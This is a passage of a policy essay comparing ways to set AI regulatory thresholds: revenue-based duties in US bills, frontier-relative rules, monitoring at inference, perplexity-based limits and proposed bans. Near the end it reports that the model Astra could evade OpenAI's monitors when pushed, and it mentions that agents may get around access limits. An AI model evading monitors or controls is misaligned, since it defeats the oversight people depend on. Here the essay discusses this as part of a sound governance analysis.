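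The trial also takes three months, because the question includes that time limit. A developer that wants to release the model sooner has to run a shorter trial and forecast the rest. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities on gains from secret data or equipment.

In return, the verdict has a definite scope. If somebody finds a cleverer method after two years of work, a verdict about what three months of work can achieve still holds. But once the method is public, the same five programmers can copy it in an afternoon, so the right verdict changes even though the model hasn't.

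Goemans and colleagues therefore want evaluation to continue after release. Developers would watch agent leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques and retest their older models. They would need to keep staff on every model still in use, and they would still miss any method an attacker keeps private. Retesting also comes too late for a model whose parameters anyone can download, since the developer can't take them back.

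### Rules that follow the frontier

A rule can avoid absolute levels by comparing a system with the best current ones. For example, a 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing covers systems that are no more than a year behind. If the best model has an index score of 170 and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the rule covers every model above about 156. Adding two points to every score would not change which models are covered, so the rule avoids one of the problems with a fixed line at 162.

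A rule that compares a model with the frontier still needs a scale. A model might be six months behind in coding and 18 months behind in mathematics, and the rule would have to specify which subject counts. The regulator also needs to know where the frontier is, but the best models may be unreleased.

A more serious problem is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank. A model with a score of 160 would fall outside the rule in about three and a half months, just because others had moved ahead, but any ability it had to help a novice make a weapon would remain. A relative rule is better suited to duties that should fall on whoever is at the frontier, such as letting outsiders examine new training methods, than to controlling a known danger.

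Another option is to limit how fast frontier capability grows, and OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a yearly cap. The cap would not depend on a particular capability level, but it would require a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. The dispute over whether Anthropic's pace had doubled shows how hard such a cap would be to enforce.

### Duties on companies

An accountant can check a company's revenue without testing a model. Two American proposals from 2026, both sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, use revenue as a criterion. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that their June draft covered companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model. The second condition still requires a definition of "frontier".

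Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has more tiers, which the newsletter amuseonx describes in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Large developers must publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check each year that they follow it. Very large developers must also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough, including for models they use only internally. A developer is very large if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.

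Rules like these suit the research-speed threshold, which already describes a company rather than a model. They also cover every harness and unreleased model, so a company can't escape them by splitting its work among several models.

But a company's size is a poor sign of how dangerous its models are. Because the top tier requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that had spent $30 billion and earned $4 billion would be exempt from the continuing assessment. A company that kept its best model for internal research might have very little revenue, yet could be the one that most needs watching. Cheap but capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1 in its day, would also be exempt.

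The bill also leaves much of the defining to the companies, since each framework has to set out thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company's revenue determines whether it must write these thresholds, and the licensed organisation then has to judge whether they are adequate. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which again requires a judgement about danger.

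The newsletter warns that there may be too few assessors. If only three firms qualify and an appointment takes nine months, the wait would in effect be a ban, and established companies could survive it longer than new ones. The bill does require a yearly government study of the assessor market. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review instead, which would have companies waiting for the government rather than for private assessors.

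### Duties on systems, clouds and inference

Someone who builds a much more capable system around another company's model may understand that system's dangers better than the model's developer does. Goemans and colleagues suggest that such builders take on some of the testing and safeguards that developers now handle, which would address improvements that appear only after release. Asking the same of every language-learning app would be wasteful, so the duty has to depend on how much the system adds to its base model. That means measuring both the base model and the system built on it, and GPT-6 Astra's scores under two harnesses show how much the result could depend on which set-up the regulator treats as ordinary.

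Some rules for AI agents don't depend on measuring ability. For example, a rule can require that an agent carry an identifier and have access only to the accounts its task requires. WLRN reports that a bill announced in September, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them. Such rules limit what an agent can reach, although a capable agent may find a way around them.

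Duties could also fall on cloud companies, because they run most of the inference. They could check who their customers are, scan some of the work for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computing. Goemans and colleagues doubt that dangerous use would stand out. AISI's tests support this doubt, because an attempt at its simulated attack on a company network cost only about $80. A rule that flagged spending of that size would also flag many ordinary programmers.

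*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines duties attached to inference more systematically, classifying 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules when a model runs. It rates each from 1 (at least one major provider already uses the necessary technology) to 4 (no working version exists), and gives 15 of them a 1.

That figure covers only whether the technology exists. A provider may already log its customers' requests, but a regulator would also need to trust the logs. Ansari rates no mechanism as adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the models itself, and finds that fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, though controls in the surrounding platform can survive it. The ratings were fairly consistent in a limited check, in which a second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

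Duties on inference fill a gap left by thresholds for training compute, but they require monitoring individual requests, which intrudes on privacy much more than inspecting a training run does. Customers can hide heavy use by dividing it among accounts, which is easy with separate attempts at a problem but harder with one long chain of reasoning. This monitoring also does not cover people who download a model and run it on their own machines.

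### Limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry limit AI capability relative to people rather than to other AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman put forward two principles. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

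They did not give a number. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

A capability limit defined relative to people has to specify whether those people can use AI. If they can, their abilities rise with every new model, and the limit may never take effect. If they cannot, whether a model has reached the limit still depends on how different fields are weighted.

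OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, avoids that comparison without solving it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days earlier by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the logarithm of perplexity on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model.

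Pachocki proposed a shared limit that developers wouldn't cross until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative abilities between scores of about 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He also didn't give a human score, so the scale can't yet be used to measure how far AI is ahead of people.

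He also acknowledged that the measure misses reasoning, which greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. This is a severe fault for reasoning models. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two as nearly equal. OpenAI's essay calls for other evaluations alongside perplexity, but telling these two models apart would depend mostly on those evaluations.

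Another weakness is that the lowest possible error is unknown, because some of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. Reducing the error from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but 13% if it is 0.30.

Most of the responses came before the essay, when Pachocki published the scores. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and urged other companies to publish theirs. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, immediately published a score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own data. The scores were directly comparable only because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and another splits it into 80, and both predict the whole passage equally well, a score of 0.8 for the first becomes 1.0 for the second. Suleyman suggested measuring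 by the length of the text instead, which removes this discrepancy.

Other reactions were more critical. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph came from how the company measured the scores. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers warned that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

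The essay of 30 November narrows the first of these gaps a little by proposing that the first milestone concern monitorability, or how well people can keep track of what a model is doing. A rule could require a direct test of this, whatever the model's capability score. For example, evaluators might hide harmful actions in a model's work, and the developer could train a successor only if the monitors caught 95% of them. But Astra could evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers pushed it to, so a good result on planted examples might not carry over to a model that was trying to hide something.

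Amodei (2026) published a competing plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on the same day. One of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit on AI that develops its own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that this could require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for such work. A fixed wait has the advantage of slowing fast development most. If work on the next model stopped completely during a 90-day wait, a six-month cycle would take nine months and a one-month cycle would take four. In practice, the effect would be smaller because the company would keep working with its older models. Somebody would also still have to decide which new models are "powerful".

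Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei that evening by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligence permanently. According to WLRN, they define it in their summary as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. The first half of that definition doesn't specify which humans or how many kinds of task. A court could read it as covering a model that already outdoes most people at mathematics, or as covering nothing until AI has mastered every human skill.
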